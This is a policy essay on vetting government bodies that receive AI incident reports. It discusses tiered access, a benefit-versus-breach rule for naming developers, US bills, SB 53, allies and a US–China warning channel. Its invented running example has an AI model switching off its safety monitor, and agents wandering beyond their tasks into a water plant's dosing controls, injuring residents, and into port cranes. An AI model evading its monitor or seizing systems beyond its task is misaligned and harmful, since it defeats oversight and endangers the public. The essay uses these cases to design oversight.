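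It would probably work best for a legislature to write the rules, inspectors general to supply the evidence on security, and an outside panel to judge the rest and make the decision. The panel should hear Halden's evidence about an agency but shouldn't give Halden a vote.

### What developers say they will share

Halden can refuse to report to an agency only when reporting is voluntary, so the conditions that developers set for themselves matter mainly under voluntary schemes. But those conditions also suggest what developers will ask of a compulsory scheme.

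In late 2025 the leading developers wrote little in their published policies about which agencies they would trust. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Google DeepMind would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model had reached a critical capability level, Google's term for a threshold of dangerous ability, and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording may have changed since.

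Halden's incident might not have triggered either promise. Both depend on a model's capabilities, and Corvid 4 could switch off its monitor without being capable enough to cross a threshold. The quoted promises also don't define an "appropriate" or "relevant" authority, so a company could refuse to report to an agency without saying why it didn't qualify. Stelling and colleagues found similar language in most of the policies they read, with phrases such as "may consider" used even about the decision to pause development. They accept that this flexibility may be sensible when the technology is so uncertain, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

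Developers have been more specific with each other about how shared information may be used. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets a member use what it receives for nine purposes, such as improving its safeguards, testing its models and preparing for incidents, but punishing the company that shared the information is not one of them. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. If it offered them the same terms, a research institute could easily accept, but a consumer regulator would have to promise not to punish the companies that shared information, which is part of its job. Developers seem to care at least as much about what an agency does with a report as about how securely it stores it.

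The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September also doesn't settle how to set the criteria for AI reports or check that they are met. The Associated Press says the accord consists mostly of voluntary measures, such as having auditors assess safety, and that it is unclear how much government oversight the companies would accept.

Developers could help by publishing their conditions. Halden might announce that it will send named reports to any agency that has passed an independent security test within the past year and won't use the reports in enforcement. Agencies would then know what to work on, and Halden would find it awkward to refuse one that had met the conditions.

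### Private verifiers would face a test that agencies don't

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require private firms to pass a test before examining the largest developers. Each developer would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The verifier would report at least every six months.

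The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could license a firm only after finding that the firm had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and that its plan for assessing models was adequate. The plan would describe the firm's methods, how it would keep them up to date and its staff's technical qualifications. The firm would also have to disclose its funding and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Panels of experts could advise on whether to grant or revoke a license.

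A firm would lose its license if its independence was compromised, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. The last rule would not apply if the firm had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would tell Congress every year how independent the verifiers were.

This is close to what Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to demonstrate, at least for competence and independence. But the bill sets no comparable test for the Under Secretary or the state attorneys general who opt in, though they would all read incident reports.

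There are reasons to test officials differently from verifiers, but not to exempt them from testing. Companies pay the verifiers that check them, not the officials. A developer can also replace a verifier that the Under Secretary rejects, but if the Under Secretary's own office failed a test, the federal government would lose its designated reader. Independence from industry would be too narrow a standard for officials, because the government has its own interests. The Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic, for example, arose because the department was a customer that didn't get what it wanted.

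The Under Secretary couldn't license her own office. GAO could assess it, and since GAO already has to review the verifiers under the bill, a short amendment could add government recipients to that review. GAO works for Congress, so the president can't order it to be lenient with an agency. But GAO could only report its findings, and a law that let it stop an executive agency from receiving reports might face a constitutional challenge. It would be safer for the statute itself to limit any agency with a critical weakness overdue for repair to anonymized reports.

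Under the bill, developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with room for clients. But the channel for incident reports would have to open within 180 days of enactment, even if nobody in the office could understand the reports. This makes some sense, because a late audit usually does less harm than an unreported incident. However, the staff would have to learn to understand reports while receiving them. Representative Trahan is still rewriting the bill, so there is time to change this.

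### A scheme with four tiers

The scheme below is an illustration that no government has adopted. Its main parts come from the rules for tax and infrastructure data. At each higher tier, an agency receives a more revealing version of an incident report and must provide more evidence in return. An attributed summary names the developer and describes what happened and how serious it was, but leaves out logs, attachments and any weakness that the developer hasn't fixed.

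| | 1. Totals | 2. Anonymized reports | 3. Attributed summaries | 4. Full attributed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | None | Withstood a test by skilled attackers in the past year; no critical repair overdue | As tier 2, plus a log that gives a reason for each access | Separate system tested against state-level attack; vetted staff |
| Technical competence | None | A named reader with a specialist to consult | Finds at least three of the four serious reports in a blind test of 20 | As tier 3, plus expertise in the field the incident concerns |
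| Capacity to act | None | A stated use, such as warning other developers | Can question the developer within a day | Can demand documents and have a model stopped, alone or by written agreement with another body; passes a surprise drill |
| Independence | None | Declares its dealings with developers; agrees not to work out who filed | No contract, investment or commercial dispute with the developer, or else a substitute reader | As tier 3, plus a record of outside instructions, open to auditors |
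| Who checks | First recipient, which checks the totals | Inspector general or state equivalent | Outside panel | Outside panel and national audit office |
| Renewal | None | Every two years, with a yearly security test | Every year | Every year, with a surprise test in between |
| Grounds for suspension | None for the reader; no totals if they cover too few incidents | Breach, overdue repair or attempt to identify the developer | As tier 2, or use of a report for a forbidden purpose | As tier 3, or failure of the surprise test |

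Security requirements increase most between the first and second tiers, because a detailed anonymized report is often enough to identify the developer. Competence and capacity matter more from the third tier up, because an agency can do little with the name if it can't think of a good question or has no way to ask it.

An agency must meet every requirement in a tier, and a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Otherwise an agency with excellent security but no power to act could qualify for the full file. The scheme does let an agency rely on another agency's capacity. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), explains that an order from the Secretary of Commerce would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If every agency needed its own power to do this, only Commerce could reach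 the fourth tier. A written agreement to alert Commerce is a reasonable substitute, provided that the agency has practiced using it.

Analysts also need to update their skills often. Kolt and colleagues expect developers' safety tests and reporting practices to keep changing, so an analyst who could interpret last year's logs may misread this year's.

An incident file also grows over time. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A summary that is harmless in March might need much better protection in May, when the developer adds its analysis of the cause. The first recipient should therefore review each update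 as it arrives and decide what each agency may see.

Some agencies will think a summary leaves out something they need. Under the FRONTIER Act, if an attorney general thinks the public version of a verifier's assessment hides too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the deletions and may read the original. The same procedure would work for incident summaries, but with a limit of a day or two while the problem is ongoing.

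### Halden's report in three offices

Suppose three invented bodies want Halden's report on Corvid 4, and the law lets Halden file it once and send each body the version for its tier.

The state emergency office does very well on its drill because its job includes answering calls at 3 a.m. It also passes its security test. But it has no AI specialists, and its best analyst finds only one of the four serious reports, about as many as random selection would find. The office therefore gets the anonymized version, which lets it warn other state agencies that models sometimes pick up stray passwords but doesn't let it call Halden. It could move up a tier by hiring or borrowing one good analyst.

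The national AI institute finds all four serious reports. It has no legal power over Halden but has an agreement with the ministry that has that power, and in the drill it reaches the right official there within two hours. During the security test, the attackers get into staff email but not into the separate system that holds the reports. The panel approves the institute for the fourth tier on the condition that staff stop discussing reports by email, and schedules another test in three months. The institute finds the memory problem in the full log and asks Halden to rerun the job.

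The consumer regulator has good security and strong legal powers, and with a consultant's help it finds three of the four serious reports. Its ongoing investigation into whether Halden misled its customers doesn't disqualify it, because enforcing the law is not a commercial dispute. It receives the attributed summary, which is enough to show that Halden's claims about its monitoring may be false, and it can use its legal powers to demand the rest.

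It makes sense to give Halden's name to the regulator but not to the emergency office, because the regulator has a use for it and the emergency office doesn't yet. Halden may well complain, since the regulator is the agency most likely to fine it and the emergency office poses no threat.

### When to share the name

A tier sets the most that an agency may see. Someone still has to decide whether a particular report should go out with the name on it. That official can adapt the rough test for onward sharing and share the name when

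B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit of adding the name, p is the chance of a breach while the agency holds the report, and L is the extra loss if the stolen copy is the named one. Both B and L measure the difference that the name makes. If thieves could do $10 million of damage with the anonymized version and $30 million with the attributed one, L is $20 million.

These numbers are invented. Suppose that another incident like Corvid 4's would cost $20 million. The national institute has a 5% chance of preventing it with the anonymized report and a 15% chance with the attributed one. The name adds 10 percentage points, so B is $2 million. The state office has a 5% chance without the name and 5.5% with it, so B is only $100,000. The consumer regulator's benefit comes from correcting a false claim, which would be worth $10 million to Halden's customers. It has a 20% chance of doing this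 with the name and no chance without it, so B is again $2 million.

| Agency | Yearly chance of a breach | Report kept for | B | p × L | Share the name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | 2% | 3 years | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| National institute, weaker security | 5% | 3 years | $2.0 million | $2.9 million | No |
| National institute, weaker security | 5% | 1 year | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | Yes |
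| State emergency office | 2% | 3 years | $0.1 million | $1.2 million | No |
| Consumer regulator | 2% | 3 years | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | Yes |

The institute should get the developer's name in the first row but not in the second, where its security is weaker. In the third row, its security is still weaker, but it should get the name because it deletes the report after a year, which is much cheaper than rebuilding its network. The state office shouldn't get the name, even though its security matches the institute's in the first row, because it can do so little with it.

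Dividing B by L gives the highest risk of a breach worth taking, which for the institute is 10% over the whole time it keeps the report. Nobody knows the true probability to the nearest percentage point, but an official only has to judge whether it is above or below 10%.

Agreeing on what counts as a loss is harder. Suppose that $16 million of the $20 million is business that Halden would lose because customers learned about its poor controls. Halden would count this as a loss, but a consumer advocate wouldn't, because customers leaving a careless company for a better one is not obviously a loss to society. By the advocate's count, L is $4 million, and the institute should get the name even with weaker security and three years of storage (14.3% of $4 million is about $570,000). Even the state office would qualify if it deleted the report after a year, since 2% of $4 million is $80,000, slightly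 less than its benefit of $100,000. Legislators should decide in advance which losses count, because that decision can matter more than how secure each body's servers are.

The rule can also go wrong when officials apply it to one agency at a time. Once the institute is working on the problem, a second institute with the same skills adds much less than $2 million in benefit, but its copy of the report is just as easy to steal. B should therefore include only the benefit an agency adds beyond what the agencies that already have the name provide. L should include the damage a leak would do to other developers' willingness to write candid reports, which could easily exceed the damage to Halden.

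### Whether government would be grading itself

If one part of government decides whether another may read Halden's report, the government is in a sense overseeing itself, as it was when the IRS gave taxpayers' addresses to ICE.

For most agencies, the problem is smaller than it sounds. A national auditor who works for the legislature gains nothing by passing a state emergency office that should fail. The problem is much more serious when the assessor and the agency have the same boss, and the boss wants the agency to have the data. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and nobody would have to approve her office. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gives this one official nearly all of the Act's responsibilities. It also expresses low expectations of the government's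 existing AI testing center and doubt that a new office in the same department would do better. This is one person's opinion, but an untested office with that much responsibility is a strong candidate for outside assessment.

Tests with numerical results make favoritism harder. An assessor can persuade herself that a friendly agency is "reasonably competent" more easily than she can excuse an analyst who missed three of the four serious reports. The law could also let Halden demand a new inspection when it has evidence of a problem, provided it keeps filing reports in the meantime. Halden has a strong motive to find fault with agencies, and this rule would use that motive without letting Halden decide the outcome.

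A determined president could still give the reports to an agency that hasn't met the criteria. The law could at least require a public notice whenever such an agency reads reports that name the developer. The notice wouldn't get the reports back, but legislators and developers would find out within days.

### Whether developers could use high standards to avoid scrutiny

Strict criteria could also suit a developer that doesn't want anyone to read its reports. Halden's lobbyists might argue that responsible handling requires every recipient to be able to keep out the world's best intelligence services. If no agency can do that, nobody in government will receive the reports that name Halden.

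Developers' own record gives some grounds for suspicion. The safety policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had a median score of 18%, and the best scored 34%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. These scores measure different things from an agency's security grade, and low scores may be normal in such a young field. But companies that want time to improve their own practices are in a weak position to demand perfection from a government office.

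One safeguard is to compare the agency's security with the developer's. If Halden keeps the Corvid 4 log on an ordinary company server, it shouldn't be able to object that an agency with better defenses is too insecure to hold a copy. Legislators could still require stronger security from the agency, because holding reports from several developers makes it a more attractive target, but Halden couldn't use that higher standard as an excuse to withhold the log.

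The law also needs a default in case no agency qualifies. The FRONTIER Act's rule for verifiers would be a bad model, because the duty to hire a verifier would never begin if the Under Secretary never licensed one with room for clients. Under the same rule for incident reports, a developer could avoid reporting for as long as it could persuade the government to keep the standards too high for any agency to meet. Reporting should instead begin on a fixed date. If no agency has qualified by then, the best candidate should receive summaries that name the developer and should read the full files at the developer's offices. This would give developers' names to an agency with known weaknesses, but otherwise nobody in government could question Halden.

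Voluntary reporting is harder to protect because a developer can stay out. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. Halden could then lose part of its deposit if it withheld a report from an agency that had passed the test. But Halden would first have to agree to pay the deposit, and a company that intends to avoid scrutiny probably won't.

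## Emergencies, legislators and foreign governments

Vetting in advance works only if someone knows which bodies will need the reports and has the authority to inspect those bodies. In an emergency, the body that can help may be one that nobody thought to inspect. Legislators oversee the agencies that would have to vet them, and a foreign government can refuse to let inspectors in.

### California's 24-hour duty

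California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours and don't have to report to that office. According to the text that CounselStack reproduces, they must tell "an authority" suited to the nature of the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

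Halden Labs would therefore choose the recipient itself, and might choose one that has never handled a report about AI. SB 53's need-to-know duty and public-records exemption also would not cover a call to a county sheriff, though other exemptions may protect the sheriff's notes.

The duty can also begin too late, because most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. A developer that expects a first death may have no duty under this provision until somebody is hurt, unless its model has also deceived the developer.

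In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a duty that would begin earlier. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a major cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in this document would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most, by calling an always-staffed telephone line or sending a short form. The form would cover the events that led to the incident, its effects and the developer's response.

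Ortega bases the deadline on those in other dangerous industries. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report that a genetically engineered organism has escaped. Airlines must report accidents immediately. Companies in these industries know whom to call, and AI developers would too under Ortega's proposal, which makes vetting much easier than under SB 53. The agency would then coordinate the response, for instance by bringing together power companies and other agencies after an attack on the electricity grid.

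The proposal covers only models the public can already use, so it wouldn't have applied to Corvid 4's internal coding job. The form also collects information on what the developer has done, but the people who receive a warning mostly need to know what to do themselves.

### When the body that can act has no approval

Suppose Halden learns at 11 p.m. on a Saturday that a Corvid 4 agent has strayed from a customer's maintenance job into the controls of a town's water plant. The agent is raising the dose of a treatment chemical, and two residents are already in the hospital. Halden shuts the agent down but can't tell whether it left commands running at the plant. The county health department can order the plant to switch to manual control and tell people not to drink the water. It has never applied to receive incident reports, and its email server is years out of date.

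If the county had gained approval in advance, Halden could send it everything immediately. But the next emergency might involve a port or a hospital, and no inspection program could cover every local body that might need a report. Advance approval is realistic only for the few bodies likely to be called first.

Another option is a minimal warning that leaves out the developer's name: "Software has tampered with the chemical dosing at your water plant. Switch to manual control, stop the supply and test the water." The county can act on this, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from it. But a hoaxer could send the same message, and a duty officer who cuts off a town's water because of an anonymous call may lose her job. In an emergency, part of the reason to name the developer is to make the warning credible.

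An approved body can provide that credibility instead. Halden calls the national AI institute, where the duty officer can check who is calling and pass the warning to the county in the institute's name. This might add ten minutes. It works less well if the county has urgent technical questions, such as which controllers the agent reached. The quickest solution then is to put Halden's engineer on the line, and the county will learn which company he works for.

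Giving the developer's name to an unapproved body in an emergency would require a waiver, which allows immediate disclosure and a later review of the decision. The expected loss can be small if the body deletes the report soon. Suppose a county has a 15% chance of a breach in any year, and a leak of the named report would do $20 million more damage than a leak of the anonymized one. If the county keeps the report for three days, the chance of a breach in that time is about 0.12% and the expected loss is about $25,000. Even a small chance of saving a life is worth more than that. But if nobody deletes the report for five years, the chance of a breach rises to about 56% and the expected loss to about $11 million.

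The calculation assumes that no intruder is already in the system. The OCC's breach shows that this assumption can be wrong, so Halden should explain the details by telephone or let officials view the file without downloading it.

Officials may also call every request urgent. SB 53's threshold, an imminent risk of death or serious injury, would be a sensible limit. A named official should approve each waiver, which should expire after 72 hours unless the official renews it. An outside panel should review the waiver within a month and check that the county deleted the file. A body that needs a second waiver should have to apply for approval.

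Legislators should therefore adapt the criteria for emergencies. The body that takes the first call should meet all of them well before an emergency. The body that acts on the warning needn't meet the security standard if it holds the report only briefly, and clear instructions can make up for its lack of AI specialists. But it needs to be able to act on the particular problem reported.

### Notice to Congress

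The AI Incident Reporting Act, a U.S. House bill drafted by Representative Moran, would require the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten members of Congress about incident reports. Four are party leaders: the Speaker, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders. The other six are the chairs of three House committees (Science; Energy and Commerce; and Intelligence) and three Senate committees (Commerce; Energy and Natural Resources; and Intelligence).

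The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform Congress if a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and apparently 30 days otherwise. The 30-day rule is unclear because it refers to a paragraph about supplemental reports, which developers file when they learn more. Read literally, the rule would mean that Congress might never hear of a near miss that Halden described completely in its first report. This is probably a drafting mistake.

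The Secretary must "inform" the ten members about each report, which doesn't clearly require her to give them the report or name the developer. If she did give it to them, some of the bill's protections might not apply, because they cover only reports shared with an "agency", and the bill's definition of that word excludes Congress.

Read strictly, Kolt and colleagues' proposal would require someone to test these ten offices before they learned any developers' names. Giving that job to Commerce would be a bad idea. Suppose Halden had reported in May that Corvid 4 was getting into customers' control systems, and Commerce did nothing until the water plant incident in July. A House committee would want to see the May report, and the officials who had ignored it would have a strong motive to decide that the committee's computers weren't secure enough to receive it.

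The concern about security is still reasonable, since a congressional office can leak as easily as an agency can. But Congress already has ways to handle secrets without the executive approving individual members. Members may see classified information because voters elected them, without the background checks their staff must pass. The intelligence committees keep classified files in secure rooms and hold most hearings in private.

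The law on covert action is a useful model. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice of a covert operation to eight members of Congress. These are the four party leaders and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president can therefore limit how many members are told but can't choose which ones, and each party has four of the eight. By contrast, Moran's bill would give the majority party in each chamber four of that chamber's five seats. If the sponsors reintroduced the same text in January, Democrats would hold eight of the ten seats.

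Tax law offers an even closer precedent, because it has a specific rule for information that identifies a taxpayer. Section 6103 lets the chairs of the tax-writing committees demand returns from the Treasury, but a committee may receive identifying information only in a closed session, unless the taxpayer consents. The House committee obtained Donald Trump's returns under this section in November 2022, and the closed-session rule didn't stop it from voting the next month to publish them. A committee could likewise publish an incident report that names an AI developer, and the developer would have little recourse, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress.

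Legislators often don't need the developer's name. If the ten members learn that a frontier model got into a water plant, that two people are in the hospital and that the county has taken manual control, they can ask what Commerce is doing. Prompt notice also makes it harder for the executive to conceal the incident. To write a law on how models connect to industrial equipment, legislators need to know how often such incidents happen, which they can learn from anonymized reports. They need the name mainly to check on the government, for example to find out whether Commerce treated Halden gently because the government was a Halden customer.

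The independence criterion fits legislators particularly badly. A senator whose state depends on Halden for jobs is obviously biased, but she is supposed to represent her state. Making sure that her opponents see the same information at the same time is more realistic than requiring her to be independent.

Congress should meet the security criterion under its own rules, and its own security offices should do the inspections. The first notice should omit the developer's name. Leaders and senior committee members of both parties should be able to read the named report in a secure room, with help from trained staff and a log of who has read it. Neither Commerce nor Halden should be able to refuse them access. A member might still reveal the name, but Congress would have to accept that risk, because the alternative is to let the executive decide who may investigate it.

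### Sharing with allies

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have an agreement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality". Arnold and Llerena think the United States should use this rule, because the EU's AI Office will soon receive information that bears on American public safety and cybersecurity. They concede that setting up a system for this would cost something at first.

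This is closer to what Kolt and colleagues propose than most of the American texts are, because the condition must be met before any information is shared. But the Act doesn't define "adequate", and signing an agreement doesn't test whether a partner can protect the information. A partner could sign in good faith and still store the files on an insecure server. Governments could add an inspection modelled on the OECD's assessments of countries that receive bank-account data.

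Article 78(5) also refers to "regulatory authorities". The AI institutes in Britain and the United States don't regulate anyone, so it's unclear whether they qualify, although they may be the best at reading the reports. The simplest solution would be an agreement that names the institute as an adviser to a body with regulatory powers.

The institutes have worked together before. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published joint findings from their pre-release tests of one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had given both of them access, so there was no need to hide its name. An incident report is more awkward to share, because the developer may have given it to only one government, and under compulsion.

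Suppose Halden files its report with the AI Office, which asks the British institute whether Corvid 4 switched off its monitor because of the memory problem. To test the model, the institute needs its name. If the AI Office only wants to know whether other models behave this way, an anonymized description is enough.

Allied institutes should meet the same criteria as domestic ones. The sending government should ask for a recent independent security test as well as an agreement. The agreement should require the recipient to get the sender's consent before passing the report on, even to its own police. The sender should also normally tell the developer that it is sharing the report, because public-records law in the other country may be quite different, and Halden might know of a risk there that the AI Office doesn't.

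### The US–China incident channel

A rival government won't accept another country's inspectors, and it may be one of the attackers the security criterion is meant to keep out. Even so, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to talks with China in Switzerland in 2024 hoping for an emergency channel, but the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to export controls. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea in May 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip controls out of the proposal.

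Days later both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ mainly in the White House's use of the term super intelligence, or SI, for the technology. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify a warning or what the warning would contain.

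Public statements added little in the following two months. Bessent said in November that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him directly in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that officials still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

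Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. None of these accounts describes a working channel between the two governments.

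In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts disagree somewhat about when a government should use the channel. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test if the victim had been Chinese, but probably not Chan's.

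Triolo also points out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report. The US government can't warn China about an incident it hasn't heard of, and the federal reporting bills haven't passed. Moran's bill doesn't mention sharing with foreign governments. Its exception for preventing risks to national security or public safety might allow a warning, but it isn't clear whether "public safety" includes the safety of people in China.

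### What to tell a rival

The table shows what an American warning might contain if a Corvid 4 agent got into the software that runs the cranes at a Chinese port.

| Part of the warning | Why China needs it | Does it identify Halden? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent has entered the port's crane controls | To find the problem | No |
| Disconnect the remote accounts and stop the cranes | To prevent injuries | No |
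| No government ordered this | To avoid treating an accident as an attack | No, but China may not believe it without evidence |
| The network addresses that the agent is using | To block it | Often, if the addresses belong to Halden |
| How the agent got past Halden's monitoring | Rarely needed to stop the harm | Possibly, and it would help an attacker |

The first two lines may be enough to prevent injuries. The third matters most between rivals, because a port official who sees an American program moving his cranes may reasonably suspect the American military. Naming Halden would help because China could compare the warning with what it knows about the company and its customers. The name wouldn't prove anything, because a government disguising an attack could also name a private company.

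Sometimes the sender can't avoid revealing the name. If thieves are running a stolen copy of Corvid 4 on Chinese servers, the police need a description of the files to find them, and that description will identify the model. If thousands of Chinese companies have downloaded a model's public weights, a warning that doesn't name the model is useless to them.

The earlier rule for sharing names, B > p × L, still works with a rival state, but the sender should set p, the chance of a breach, at 100%, because the recipient may exploit the information. If exposing Halden would cost $20 million, the name has to be worth more than $20 million in prevented harm. Suppose the agent could do $1 billion of damage at the port. If the name raises the chance of stopping it by 10 percentage points, it is worth $100 million and she should share it, but if it raises the chance by only one point, it is worth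 $10 million and she shouldn't. The loss may also be larger than after an ordinary leak, since a state can do more with the information than most thieves can.

China would never submit to the criteria for recipients, and an American assessor could hardly approve it if it did, so the sender has to waive them and strictly limit the content instead. The warning should contain only what China needs to stop the harm and recognize it as an accident. A senior official should have to approve any addition that names the developer, and should tell the developer about it. The original incident report should never go through the channel, because Halden would write much less in its reports if it thought Beijing might read them.

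The American office that sends the warnings needs vetting too. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue took place under US-China trade consultations. The officials who lead it, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, therefore also bargain over tariffs. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department helped write November's new restrictions on chips. An official in that position might delay a warning to avoid weakening his side before a negotiation. Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions, could do this work, and they would have less reason to wait.

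The US government will receive warnings from other governments as well as send them. If a Chinese company's AI agent gets into an American hospital's computer systems, US officials will want to know which company built it. The Chinese government is unlikely to tell them if the US has never named a developer in its own warnings.
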